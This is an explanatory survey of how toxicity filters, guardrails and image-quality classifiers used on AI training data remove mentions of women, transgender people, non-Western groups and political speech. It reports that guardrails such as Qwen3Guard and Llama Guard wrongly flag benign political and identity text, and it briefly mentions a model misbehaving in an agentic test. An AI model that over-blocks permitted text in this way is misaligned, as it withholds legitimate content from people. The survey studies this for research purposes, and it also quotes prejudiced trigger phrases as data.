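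Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically worsen the under-representation of women. The table supports this for every harm filter except Perspective, but the effect is small. Women account for 21.5 percent of mentions before filtering and 21.2 percent after the Shutterstock list is applied. The quality classifiers raise women's share, to 22.1 percent with Wikipedia as the reference corpus and 24.7 percent with Reddit-linked pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier give these results less weight because quality classifiers don't target harm. But a developer who used the Shutterstock list and either quality classifier would probably end up with a slightly larger share of mentions going to women than before filtering.

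For Perspective, the gap between 0.13 and 0.11 percent amounts to four or five mentions per sample, which could easily be chance. The Shutterstock list probably removes more in practice than the table shows, because the audit counted only sentences that contained a listed word, whereas C4's rule deleted the whole page.

Filters with the same purpose also flagged different sentences. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences as harmful and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that Dolma's classifier did. The five most frequent matches for Hatebase, a list of hateful terms, included "married to", which must appear in many harmless biographies.

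Developers also cannot rely on a quality classifier to remove abuse. The classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages kept 55 percent of all sentences but 69 percent of those the other filters flagged as harmful. The Wikipedia version kept 85 percent of all sentences and at least 90 percent of the flagged ones.

All these results concern people well known enough to have an entry in Wikidata, which covers more men than women and more Westerners than people from elsewhere. A filter might treat sentences about private individuals differently.

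### Epistemic erasure

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) extended the audit to guardrails, the models that check prompts and answers while an AI system is in use. The paper uses "epistemic erasure" to mean that filters remove mentions of marginalised groups before training and guardrails suppress them again later.

The term draws on philosophical work about epistemic injustice, the wronging of people as knowers. In one form, hermeneutical injustice, some experiences are poorly understood because the people who have them were shut out of activities that shape shared concepts, such as scholarship and journalism, according to Wikipedia's *Epistemic injustice*. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, by Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, applies the idea to AI systems. A filter could contribute to such an injustice if it removed most accounts of a group's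 life, leaving a model to describe the group in outsiders' terms. The 2026 audit measured how filters flagged sentences but did not train any models, so it provides no direct evidence that filtering makes a model understand anyone less well.

The researchers started with 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl. They searched these for gender identity and nationality terms, and looked up named people's gender and country of birth in Wikidata. They then ran four filters: the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's toxicity classifier, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. At least one filter flagged 72,659 sentences. For comparison, they took 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same documents. The three guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which other researchers had released with a safety benchmark.

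### How much the systems agree

Two systems that each flag few sentences will agree most of the time even if they choose at random, because both leave most sentences alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a filter and a guardrail each flag 100 of 1,000 sentences. By chance they would agree on 82 percent of the sentences, nearly all of them sentences that neither flags. If they flag 55 of the same sentences, they agree on 91 percent, and kappa is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5.

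Stranisci and colleagues found about that level of agreement between the Shutterstock list and two of the guardrails, Qwen3Guard (0.504) and MD-Judge (0.498). A list that programmers wrote to clean up search suggestions therefore overlaps considerably with the output of two models trained for safety. The other three filters agreed only weakly with the guardrails. For HateBERT this was almost inevitable, because it flagged only about one sentence in a thousand and could not match a guardrail that flagged many more.

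MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well (0.604), but Llama Guard agreed much less with either (0.340 and 0.301). On sentences that no filter had flagged, 69 percent of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters was built to detect. Accounts differ on whose judgement Llama Guard follows. Stranisci and colleagues trace its categories to Meta's usage policy, while Chance and Chang trace them to a public standard from MLCommons, whose working group includes companies, academics and civil society groups.

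### Flag rates by group

The Shutterstock list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people more often than cisgender people, and of women more often than men.

| Group mentioned | Shutterstock list | Dolma's classifier | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
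| Men | 47.3% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2% | 31.0% | 51.8% | 59.9% | 82.7% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated the new rates only among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so these are not removal rates for a whole corpus, and they are difficult to compare between groups. In the earlier audit, the same Shutterstock list removed 2 to 4 percent of mentions, compared with half or more here. Suppose the filters together flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 100 of 1,000 about cisgender people. If the word list flags 77 of the first 100 and 49 of the second, its rates are 77 and 49 percent, even though the filters together remove 10 percent of each group's sentences.

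The figures don't fit that description either. If every sentence has at least one flag, the four filters' rates must add up to at least 100 percent, but for men they add up to 77 percent. The researchers may have used a larger set of sentences than they describe, or the paper may contain an error. The text also doesn't match the detailed results for non-binary people. It describes all three guardrails as more sensitive to them than to men, but Llama Guard's rate for non-binary people was 18.9 percent, slightly below its rate for men, and MD-Judge's was 23.8 percent, well below its rate for men.

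Sexual vocabulary may explain much of the guardrails' pattern. Qwen3Guard's rate is within nine points of the Shutterstock list's in every row of the table. If pages that mention women or transgender people contain more sexual material, both systems will flag those pages more often, however they treat the identity terms themselves. Comparing sentences that differ only in the group named would separate the two effects, but the audit didn't do this.

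Other evidence suggests that identity terms alone can lead a filter to flag text. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that two of three general-purpose language models flagged a sentence in which a person says that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. The sentence contains no insult, threat or sexual detail.

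Llama Guard flagged 96 percent of Central American mentions, compared with 32 percent for the neighbouring Caribbean and 30 percent for Northern America. The Central American figure looks like an artefact. The appendix doesn't give the number of sentences for the region, but Hatebase flagged 0.2 percent of them, which requires at least 400 or so, so a tiny sample doesn't explain the result. It is more likely that many of the sentences came from a few websites that repeat the same sexual text, such as adverts built from a template. The confidence intervals are calculated as if each sentence were independent, so hundreds of copies of one advert would make the result seem far more certain than it is.

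Mentions of a group also differ from text written by its members. A rant against transgender people counts as a transgender mention, even though removing it silences no transgender author. The audit would miss the removal of a transgender woman's gardening blog if the blog never mentioned her gender.

### What two students would keep

Two linguistics students, a man and a woman interning with the research team, read 500 of the sentences. They decided whether to remove each one and could explain what harm keeping or removing it might cause. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences a filter had flagged and 91.3 percent of those a guardrail had flagged.

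Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed. Their sample therefore probably contains fewer sentences that every system flags than a random sample of flagged text would, and those sentences are more likely to be clearly harmful. These students would probably keep a smaller share of all flagged text than of this sample.

The students agreed on 85 percent of the sentences, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46 because both usually chose to keep. They disagreed about 75 sentences, and these figures imply that they agreed on removing at most about 46. Two people with stricter views could have produced a very different result. The researchers call the annotation a first pass, enough to show that people often disagree with the systems but not to show how judgements vary between cultures.

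They also grouped the students' explanations by subject.

| Subject | Reason to remove | Sentences | Reason to keep | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Sexualised commodification | 41 | Visibility of sex workers | 22 |
| Race | Racialised objectification | 32 | Representation of the group | 37 |
| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | Political viewpoint | 54 |
| Risk | Invitation to risky behaviour | 35 | Practical information | 76 |
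| Hate | Hate speech and discrimination | 14 | First-person testimony | 16 |

Some of these distinctions are hard to apply. An advert for a webcam site appears as an example of commodification, while an advert for call girls in Hyderabad appears as an example of visibility. The case for keeping practical information is clearer. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, and one student wanted to keep it for people with the condition.

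### Political text

Preserving a viewpoint was given as a reason to keep 54 sentences, while slanted framing was given as a reason to remove 17. One of the sentences is an accusation that the Democratic Party uses asylum as a pretext to bring in foreigners and win votes. None of the four filters flagged it, but all three guardrails did. One student objected that removing it would lose "some political points of view".

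Another reader could call the same sentence slanted, since it presents an accusation about motives as fact. Still, the students' preference for keeping political text suggests that they considered one-sidedness a weak reason for deletion. But the three-to-one ratio is weak evidence of what the public would want, because it comes from two annotators whose politics are unknown.

None of the four filters has a category for politics, but some guardrails do. Qwen3Guard's "Politically Sensitive Topics" category accounted for 23 percent of its unsafe verdicts on sentences that no filter had flagged. Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team that built Qwen3Guard, defines the category narrowly, as deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures that are "demonstrably untrue" and could deceive or harm people. Under that definition, an opinion about asylum policy should not qualify.

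In practice the guardrail flags more than the definition covers. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested it on 665 prompts from Taiwan, about 532 of which annotators considered safe. The guardrail wrongly flagged 21 of the safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. One was a request to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the Russia-Ukraine war. The annotators regarded this as ordinary civic discussion, though Chu and colleagues note that it would be sensitive in some other Mandarin-speaking regions.

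Those errors occurred in strict mode. Qwen3Guard has three labels, "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial". Strict mode treats "controversial" as unsafe, while loose mode treats it as safe. In the Taiwanese test, strict mode produced about three times as many false alarms as loose mode. Stranisci and colleagues also counted "controversial" as unsafe in their main results, so those figures reflect strict mode.

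Qwen trained versions of a model on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, then labeled a text controversial if the versions classified it differently. The label is not based on judgments from people with opposing views. It identifies texts near the model's boundary between safe and unsafe, so a text that sharply divides the public could fall well to one side of that boundary and never receive the label.

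Other guardrails have broader political categories. The risk list in *SingGuard* (2026) includes advocacy "aimed at fundamentally changing or overthrowing an existing political system", as well as insults and malicious caricature of officials. Read literally, the list would cover many newspaper cartoons and a peaceful campaign to turn a monarchy into a republic. It refers to "active" categories, so an operator can presumably switch some off.

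Even when the category is fixed, a model's verdict can depend on the political outlook it adopts. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) tested how well language models given left-wing or right-wing personas identified hate speech against political groups. With a left-wing persona, a small Llama model flagged more posts, whichever side they attacked. Two larger models, one Llama and one Qwen, became more sensitive to attacks on the persona's own side.

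## Image datasets: DALL·E 2 and DataComp

Text filters aimed at sexual words tend to remove more mentions of women than of men. OpenAI found a similar pattern in 2022 when it filtered images to train its image generator DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company filtered the data, the problems this caused and how it fixed them.

### Filtering sexual and violent images

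OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. It wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content so that the model would not learn to produce them. Its staff defined each category, collected a few hundred examples that did or did not fit, and trained a classifier on them. To correct the classifier's mistakes, they then had people label images it had flagged, most of which were harmless, and images that resembled ones it had missed.

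OpenAI set the cut-offs to catch nearly all the bad images, even if that meant deleting many harmless ones. It reasoned that a developer can more easily train a model on something new later than remove what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the deleted images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. The second version generally produced less explicit material, as intended. But when asked for "a ceo", the first version drew more men than women, while the second drew almost only men.

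OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. The company suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more of them. It suggested that the classifiers may also have been biased, for example because of how OpenAI had defined the categories. Such a classifier might delete a photograph of a woman in swimwear and keep one of a man in swimwear. OpenAI did not measure how much each cause contributed.

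The word counts alone don't explain the result for chief executives. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen only from 50 to 47.8 percent of their combined mentions. The filter may have removed a much larger share of the pictures of women in business than of pictures of women in general, or the model may have amplified a small change in its data.

### Reweighting the remaining images

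OpenAI's repair was to give some of the remaining images more influence during training. It drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained a second classifier to guess which dataset each image came from. The classifier's estimate gives each image a weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of having come from the unfiltered dataset, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. The training program multiplies the model's error on that image by 4, which has much the same effect as showing the model the image four times.

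Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images of women and 1,000 of men, and a filter removes 20 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second, leaving 800 images of women and 950 of men. Weighting each remaining image of a woman by 1 / 0.80 = 1.25 and each remaining image of a man by 1 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05 makes both groups count as 1,000 again. OpenAI's formula would give weights of 1.09 and 0.92, because the classifier is trained on equally large samples from the filtered and unfiltered datasets. Both weights are smaller by the same factor, so the groups remain balanced.

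Nobody has to name the groups in advance, but the second classifier must be fairly crude. A perfect classifier would learn the filter's exact rule and give every surviving image the same weight, which would correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that detects broad categories of image.

After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where OpenAI had noticed a bias. In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1 percent of their original levels, and those of most other words OpenAI checked also moved closer to theirs.

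### What the weights can't restore

Reweighting only works if some images of the affected kind survive the filter. If a filter deleted every photograph of breastfeeding, other pictures of women would receive higher weights instead. The word "woman" could then return to its old frequency even though the training data contained no photographs of breastfeeding.

Filtering out nearly all images of one kind is also a problem. If 5 out of 1,000 remain, each needs a weight of 200. In the same project, OpenAI found that its models sometimes reproduced training images that had many near-copies in the data. Very large weights might make this more likely too, since giving an image a large weight is similar to repeating it.

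The method also uses the unfiltered web as the standard of balance. It brings the filter's effect on men and women closer to neutral, but leaves open whether the original proportions were fair. OpenAI aimed only to stop filtering from making the model more biased, and described fixing bias in the original data as beyond the scope of the work. Even with perfect reweighting, the model would draw more male than female chief executives.

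OpenAI later applied a different standard when people used DALL·E 2. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique for prompts such as "firefighter" that don't specify a person's race or gender. After OpenAI introduced it, users were 12 times as likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. For DALL·E 3, the company also made its training filters less selective. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against generating women.

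### Matching images to captions

Another common filter checks whether an image and its caption match. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) set up a public benchmark for comparing such filters. The researchers collected CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl. The captions are alt-text, which websites attach to images for screen readers and search engines, and many are useless as descriptions. Before releasing the pool, the researchers used the toxicity classifier Detoxify to remove unsafe captions and an image classifier to remove explicit pictures. The two filters rejected about 19 percent of the pairs.

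The matching filter relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts an image and a text into embeddings. Its score is the cosine similarity of the two:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the image's embedding and v is the caption's. The score is highest when they point in the same direction. DataComp's standard version of the filter keeps the highest-scoring 30 percent of pairs, which means a score of at least 0.243 with the larger CLIP model. A photograph of a dog on a beach should score well with the caption "dog on a beach" and badly with "IMG_2041". It may also score badly with an accurate caption in Bengali, because the filter can't distinguish a poor caption from one that CLIP processes poorly.

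OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with English text. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) explains that OpenAI included a pair only if its text contained a word, phrase or name from a list based on Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary database. Wikipedia's vocabulary therefore indirectly influences which images later developers keep.

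Gadre and colleagues judged filters by training models on the filtered data and testing them on 38 sets of images. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, a model trained on the whole pool scored 72.3 percent, and one trained on the 30 percent whose images and captions matched best scored 76.4 percent. The score rose to 79.2 percent when the researchers also required images to resemble ImageNet's training pictures. This added filter partly selects data for its similarity to the test, as text filters tuned to a benchmark do.

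### Which pairs the filter excluded

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) ran the CLIP filter on 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool. Using the identity terms from Dodge and colleagues' study of C4, they found that captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity terms. Nobody trained CLIP to detect offensive text, so a list of rude words can't be the cause. A photograph often doesn't show the sexual orientation its caption mentions, which might lower CLIP's score, but the researchers did not test this.

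Captions that mentioned women passed the filter 61 percent of the time, twice the overall rate. The researchers also used Amazon's face-recognition software to label about 11,000 images that each showed one face. But images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42 percent before filtering and by 64 percent afterwards, so the female share fell from about 41 to 38 percent. Girls and young women passed more often than males of the same age, but above the age of about 20, males passed more often.

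The filter was also more likely to keep captions that matched some gender stereotypes. It passed captions with "technology" or "career" more often when they also mentioned men, and captions with "queen" or "girl" more often when they also mentioned women.

Hong and colleagues call the overall pattern "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter removes already scarce groups at higher rates than common ones. Their results for race don't fit this pattern well. They grouped the faces by likeness to photographs of people who had stated their race. The filter excluded faces in the Asian group most often, followed by the White, Latino and Black groups, even though White faces made up about two thirds of the total. The race labels are uncertain, particularly for Latina women, whom the method identified correctly 65 percent of the time in a check.

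The effect of language is larger and easier to explain. English captions made up 35.5 percent of a random sample and passed the filter 48 percent of the time. Since 30 percent of all captions passed, the rate for other languages must have been about 20 percent. English would then make up about 57 percent of the filtered data.

Websites with non-Western country domains mostly had low pass rates too, and American and British news sites passed more often than those from other countries. Language explains part of the regional gap, which shrank when the researchers looked only at English captions. Some non-Western regions then had high pass rates. The researchers also note that some groups' images may come from websites with better alt-text, so unequal pass rates don't prove that CLIP treats otherwise identical image-caption pairs differently.

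*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence, from different data, of how filtering affects trained models. Its scores appear to be error rates. If so, CLIP filtering reduced errors on Western image classification in all five settings compared, but raised them by 2 to 6 percentage points on GeoDE, a test with everyday objects from different parts of the world.

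### Harmful material that still passed

Hong and colleagues also checked what the safety filters had missed. They used a service from the internet company Cloudflare to categorise the source websites of about 400,000 pairs. Of these, 4,104 came from websites classed as pornographic, violent or extremist, and the CLIP filter kept 1,038 of them, or 25 percent. This is close to the share it keeps overall, as expected of a filter that checks only whether captions match their images.

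The researchers read the captions of these pairs without opening the images. They found 211 sexually explicit captions, of which 11 passed the CLIP filter. Of the 211, some described secret filming or mentioned rape, and five contained words such as "teen" or "schoolgirl".

Eleven captions in the sample correspond to about 350,000 in the whole pool. Hong and colleagues give a 95 percent range of 250,000 to 450,000, but this is too narrow for such a small count. A standard calculation gives about 180,000 to 630,000. The true number could be higher, because they counted only English captions from websites that Cloudflare had flagged.

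In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, a later audit of the same pool, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) found credit card and passport numbers and estimated that the face-blurring software had missed at least 100 million faces. They also recount that the distributors of LAION-5B, an earlier dataset filtered with CLIP, withdrew it in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. The distributors released a version without the detected links in August 2024.

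### Image datasets in 2026

Developers still use filters like these. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) describes removing sexual content, captions with low CLIP scores and images with low aesthetic scores. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) and *WeLM-Image* (2026) also describe removing sexual images and scoring the rest for visual appeal.

An aesthetic filter depends on somebody's taste. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) studied a widely used one, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. It was trained on ratings from 294 AI enthusiasts, 18 volunteers and members of an English-language photography site. LAION's founder used his own taste to decide how to combine the three sets of ratings.

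At a common cut-off for high quality, this filter was more likely to keep images whose captions mentioned women and tended to drop those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. Taylor and colleagues also ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached the cut-off, including 60 Japanese woodblock prints but no African or Islamic art. No Greek or Roman art reached it either, so part of the explanation may be that the filter scores realistic flat pictures higher than photographs of objects.

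The open dataset MONET uses a lower cut-off on the same kind of score. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) removed small images and those with low aesthetic scores from two web collections, which left about 91 million of 2.8 billion images. They also deleted any image flagged by at least one of several safety detectors. The safety checks removed only 2.1 percent of the merged pool, far fewer images than the size and aesthetic filters removed.

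Aubin and colleagues had a model label about 5 million images by apparent cultural origin, skin tone, gender and age. European and North American settings dominated. They suggest that each user could reweight the data with such labels to match proportions they choose, instead of accepting the web's. They attribute the imbalance largely to their sources, but an audit of the finished dataset can't show how much the filters added to it.

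Stricter filtering can also make an image model worse. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes testing an additional filter that limited properties such as brightness and shape and kept 43 percent of the images. The filter lowered overall image quality and reduced the score for drawing legible text from 0.52 to 0.12, so the developers left it out.

*SeFi-Image* (2026) describes an image generator that takes prompts in Chinese and English. Its developers report scoring training images for political sensitivity and rejecting "politically sensitive content" along with pornography and gore. They describe this check for a later fine-tuning stage, which used about 650,000 images, but not for the first stage, which used 450 million. Their main account does not define "politically sensitive content", so it is unclear whether the filter would reject a campaign poster or a photograph of a peaceful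 protest.

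## Removing documents that fit a written list of unwanted statements

A developer who rejects "politically sensitive content" without defining it leaves outsiders to guess what the filter deletes. In 2021, researchers at the AI company Cohere did something more open and wrote out the statements they objected to. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, used four of these "trigger phrases":

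- "Black people are inferior to white people."
- "Social justice warriors hate the white race."
- "Antifa is anti-American." (Antifa is a loose movement of anti-fascist activists.)
- "Working class citizens are getting their jobs taken away by illegal immigrants."

Their filter deletes a document if a language model finds one of these phrases likely to come next.

### How the filter scores a page

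The researchers first trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 366 gigabytes of web text. They call this text unfiltered, but part of it was C4, which Google had already cleaned with the Shutterstock word list. They then took the opening of each document, added a trigger phrase to the end, and had the model calculate the phrase's probability:

log p(t | d) = log p(t₁ | d) + log p(t₂ | d, t₁) + log p(t₃ | d, t₁, t₂) + …

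Here d is the document, t is the phrase, and t₁, t₂ and so on are its word pieces. A document's score is the highest it gets for any of the four phrases, and the researchers deleted documents that scored above −4.0. They don't say whether they averaged over the word pieces, but they probably did. Otherwise a score of −4 would mean a 1.8 percent chance that the exact phrase comes next, which is implausibly high.

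Suppose a phrase on the list has four tokens. After a partisan blog post, the model gives them probabilities of 0.002, 0.2, 0.01 and 0.5. The natural logarithms of these average −3.3, which is high enough for the filter to delete the post. After a bread recipe, the probabilities are 0.00001, 0.1, 0.001 and 0.5, the average is −5.4, and the filter keeps the recipe. The filter can delete the blog post even if it contains no word from the phrase.

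All four phrases share one cut-off, so a phrase to which the model assigns a high probability after almost any text will cause more deletions than the others.

### What it removed

Ngo and colleagues first ran a word blocklist and then applied the new filter, which left a corpus 3.7 percent smaller than the original. Eleven Cohere employees labelled a sample of documents.

| Label | Proposed for removal | Proposed to keep |
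|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.4% | 0.7% |
| Explains or opposes harmful views | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| Harmless | 83.2% | 92.7% |
| Unreadable or not in English | 1.6% | 5.9% |

Harmful documents were 14 times as common among the proposed removals as among the rest. But for every ten harmful documents, the filter also picked out six that explained or opposed harmful views and 88 that were harmless. These labels seem to describe the highest-scoring tenth of the corpus, so the 3.7 percent may contain a larger share of harmful text. If the labels do describe that tenth, it held about 61 percent of all the harmful documents and 45 percent of those that explained or opposed such views.

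The researchers published twelve examples of pages that scored above the cut-off for "Antifa is anti-American". They include the welcome page of a site for constitutional conservatives, a forum post comparing religious morality to food from the trash, a report on Donald Trump's complaints about German cars, and a newspaper's rules for reader comments. None of the twelve attacks people for their race. With this phrase, the filter seems to have detected American political argument in general. The researchers also found that phrases about politics identified harmful text better than phrases about sexism or homophobia did, possibly because the corpus contained so much news.

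All four phrases express views found mainly on the political right, and the one about jobs is a common claim in election campaigns. The filter is not neutral in intent, because its designers chose which viewpoints to target. They openly say the choice reflects "our specific set of values".

### Effects on the models

Ngo and colleagues trained models with 355 million parameters on different versions of the corpus. They measured toxicity by scoring 5,000 outputs from each model with Perspective, so the toxicity scores reflect Perspective's biases. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The final column gives perplexity on a standard collection of sentences, where lower is better.

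| Training data | Maximum toxicity | LAMBADA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.93 | 68.0% | 41.3 |
| Blocklist only | 0.88 | 62.2% | 46.7 |
| Blocklist and all four phrases | 0.78 | 67.5% | 43.5 |
| Blocklist and the "social justice warriors" phrase | 0.75 | 69.1% | 44.2 |

The filter reduced toxic output with little downside, but some of the results are odd. Using one phrase worked slightly better than using all four. The blocklist lowered LAMBADA accuracy by almost six points, but deleting more text recovered most of that loss. The data alone can hardly explain this, so the training runs may have differed in some other way.

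The researchers suspected that filtered models did worse partly because the benchmarks contained toxic text. About 2.3 percent of the sentences in the perplexity test included a blocklisted word. But removing such examples from the tests didn't improve the results. Their examples of sentences with common blocklist words also include a policy opinion, "All welfare should be ended".

### A history, a court ruling and a novel

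The filter checks whether a phrase would fit after a document, not whether the document's author agrees with the phrase. A history of segregation that opens with a governor's racist speech could make the first trigger phrase as likely as the speech alone would. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their labelling guide gives an encyclopaedia article on the history of racism as an example of text that explains harmful views. Such text was seven times as common among the documents proposed for removal as among those to be kept.

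The paper reports no separate results for court rulings or fiction. The model read at most 384 tokens, including the phrase, so it saw roughly the first 300 words of a document. A ruling that begins with the names of the parties and quotes the abuse ten pages later would therefore probably pass the filter, as would a novel whose racist character first speaks in chapter three. A racist pamphlet with a bland introduction might pass too. A short news report that quotes the same words in its first paragraph is more likely to be removed.

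Stronger models also confuse quoting a view with holding it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested GPT-4 on replies that repeat a hateful or false claim to rebut it. GPT-4 classified 9 percent of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10 percent of those to misinformation as misinformation. These errors were over three times as common when it had failed to recognise that the reply was quoting someone. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors, and models from late 2026 may make fewer.

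### Eighty written answers

In the same year, OpenAI tried a different method that left the training corpus unchanged. Solaiman and Dennison, in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, chose eight sensitive categories, such as health, terrorism and political opinion, and wrote down the position a model should take on each, with reasons. They wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them in line with those positions. Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-3, training the finished model a little further on the answers.

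Human raters scored the outputs from 1 to 5. For the largest model, the average rose from 3.20 to 4.56 on health and from 2.55 to 4.35 on questions such as "Who is the most beautiful person?" Perspective's toxicity scores fell, and most benchmark results changed by no more than 1 percentage point. Fine-tuning on extracts from books and Wikipedia lowered toxicity less, so well-written text alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the raters had a guide to the chosen positions and judged how well each output matched them, so their scores measure how closely the model followed OpenAI's positions, not whether people agreed with them.

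Because the positions are written down, readers can dispute specific points. Under the position on political opinion, the model should be nonpartisan unless human rights or the law are at stake, while under the one on injustice it should oppose inequality and discrimination. Solaiman and Dennison put the test question "Should two men be allowed to marry?" under injustice, which largely settles whether the model should take a side. They defend taking a position on injustice by arguing that "lack of a position is still a position", and say they worked from a US perspective because it was the one they felt able to model.

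Outsiders can examine only part of the material this way. Seventy of the 80 questions covered broad subjects such as history and government policy, and OpenAI's data policy prevented the researchers from sharing those answers. One of them asks why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and outsiders can't check which explanation the model learned.

### Filtering or fine-tuning

Jeff Wu, whose job included work on fine-tuning, made the general case for fine-tuning over filtering in the 2021 essay *Filtering vs finetuning*, using racism as the example. Wu argues that a model that never saw a racist essay may still write one on request, because it can use other essays to infer what the user wants. Wu also objects that filtering lets developers avoid deciding how the model should respond. The essay compares this to raising an anti-racist child, whose parents should teach the child about racism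 and how to oppose it rather than hide it. Wu concedes that fine-tuning is harder, since it requires good examples and difficult decisions about behaviour.

Wu also predicted that as models improved, filtering would work less well and fine-tuning would work better. The prediction about fine-tuning has held up well. PALMS had its largest effect on the largest models. More recently, Anthropic reported that training on a small set of chats in which a model advises people on ethical dilemmas eliminated misbehaviour in a test where the model acts on its own, which it never does in the chats.

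At least for factual knowledge, filtering can become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from training data. This set their largest models back the most on medicine, by as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. The researchers could still train the filtered models how to behave when asked about medicine, so filtering need not rule out fine-tuning.

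Wu's argument may still hold for opinions. A model can't easily work out a drug's dosage from unrelated text, but it can probably construct an argument for a prejudice from its general knowledge of how people argue. Rathi and Radford tested only medicine. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studied text about AI systems, found that adding examples of well-behaved AI worked nearly as well without filtering as with it.

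Developers can also combine filtering with training on written principles. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal details out of the pretraining corpus, then training a separate model on written principles and merging what it learned into the final model.

### Language models that apply a written policy

Since 2025, several teams have given a language model a written policy and asked it to judge documents directly. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) describe one such policy, designed to protect histories and news. It sorts pages into safe, toxic and "topical", meaning pages that discuss a harmful subject without promoting harm. GPT-4o applied the policy to 3 million web pages. It labelled 2.1 percent of the C4 pages toxic and 6.8 percent topical, so a filter that couldn't tell the two apart might delete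 about three topical pages for each toxic one.

On 491 pages labelled by two in-house experts, GPT-4o found 79 percent of the toxic pages. It did worse on hate and violence, where it found only 61 percent of the toxic pages, and 27 percent of its toxic labels were wrong. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to pages that report someone's hateful statements, which also caused problems for trigger phrases.

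What a written policy removes also depends on which model applies it. With the same instructions, Google's Gemini 2 Flash flagged 55 percent of the toxic pages, Gemma 2 flagged 23 percent, and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs flagged 3 percent. The researchers had refined the wording on GPT-4o, which probably explains much of the gap.

Another policy treats almost any mention of politics as a risk. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had models score text from 0 (safe) to 5. A text gets 2 points for "brief, indirect mentions of political, religious beliefs, or controversial topics". Read literally, this would cover a town guide that mentions the mayor's party. Some of the smaller models they tried were even stricter, and one gave a page of Christmas worksheets 3 points for "illegal activity". The researchers chose a larger model for the final filter.

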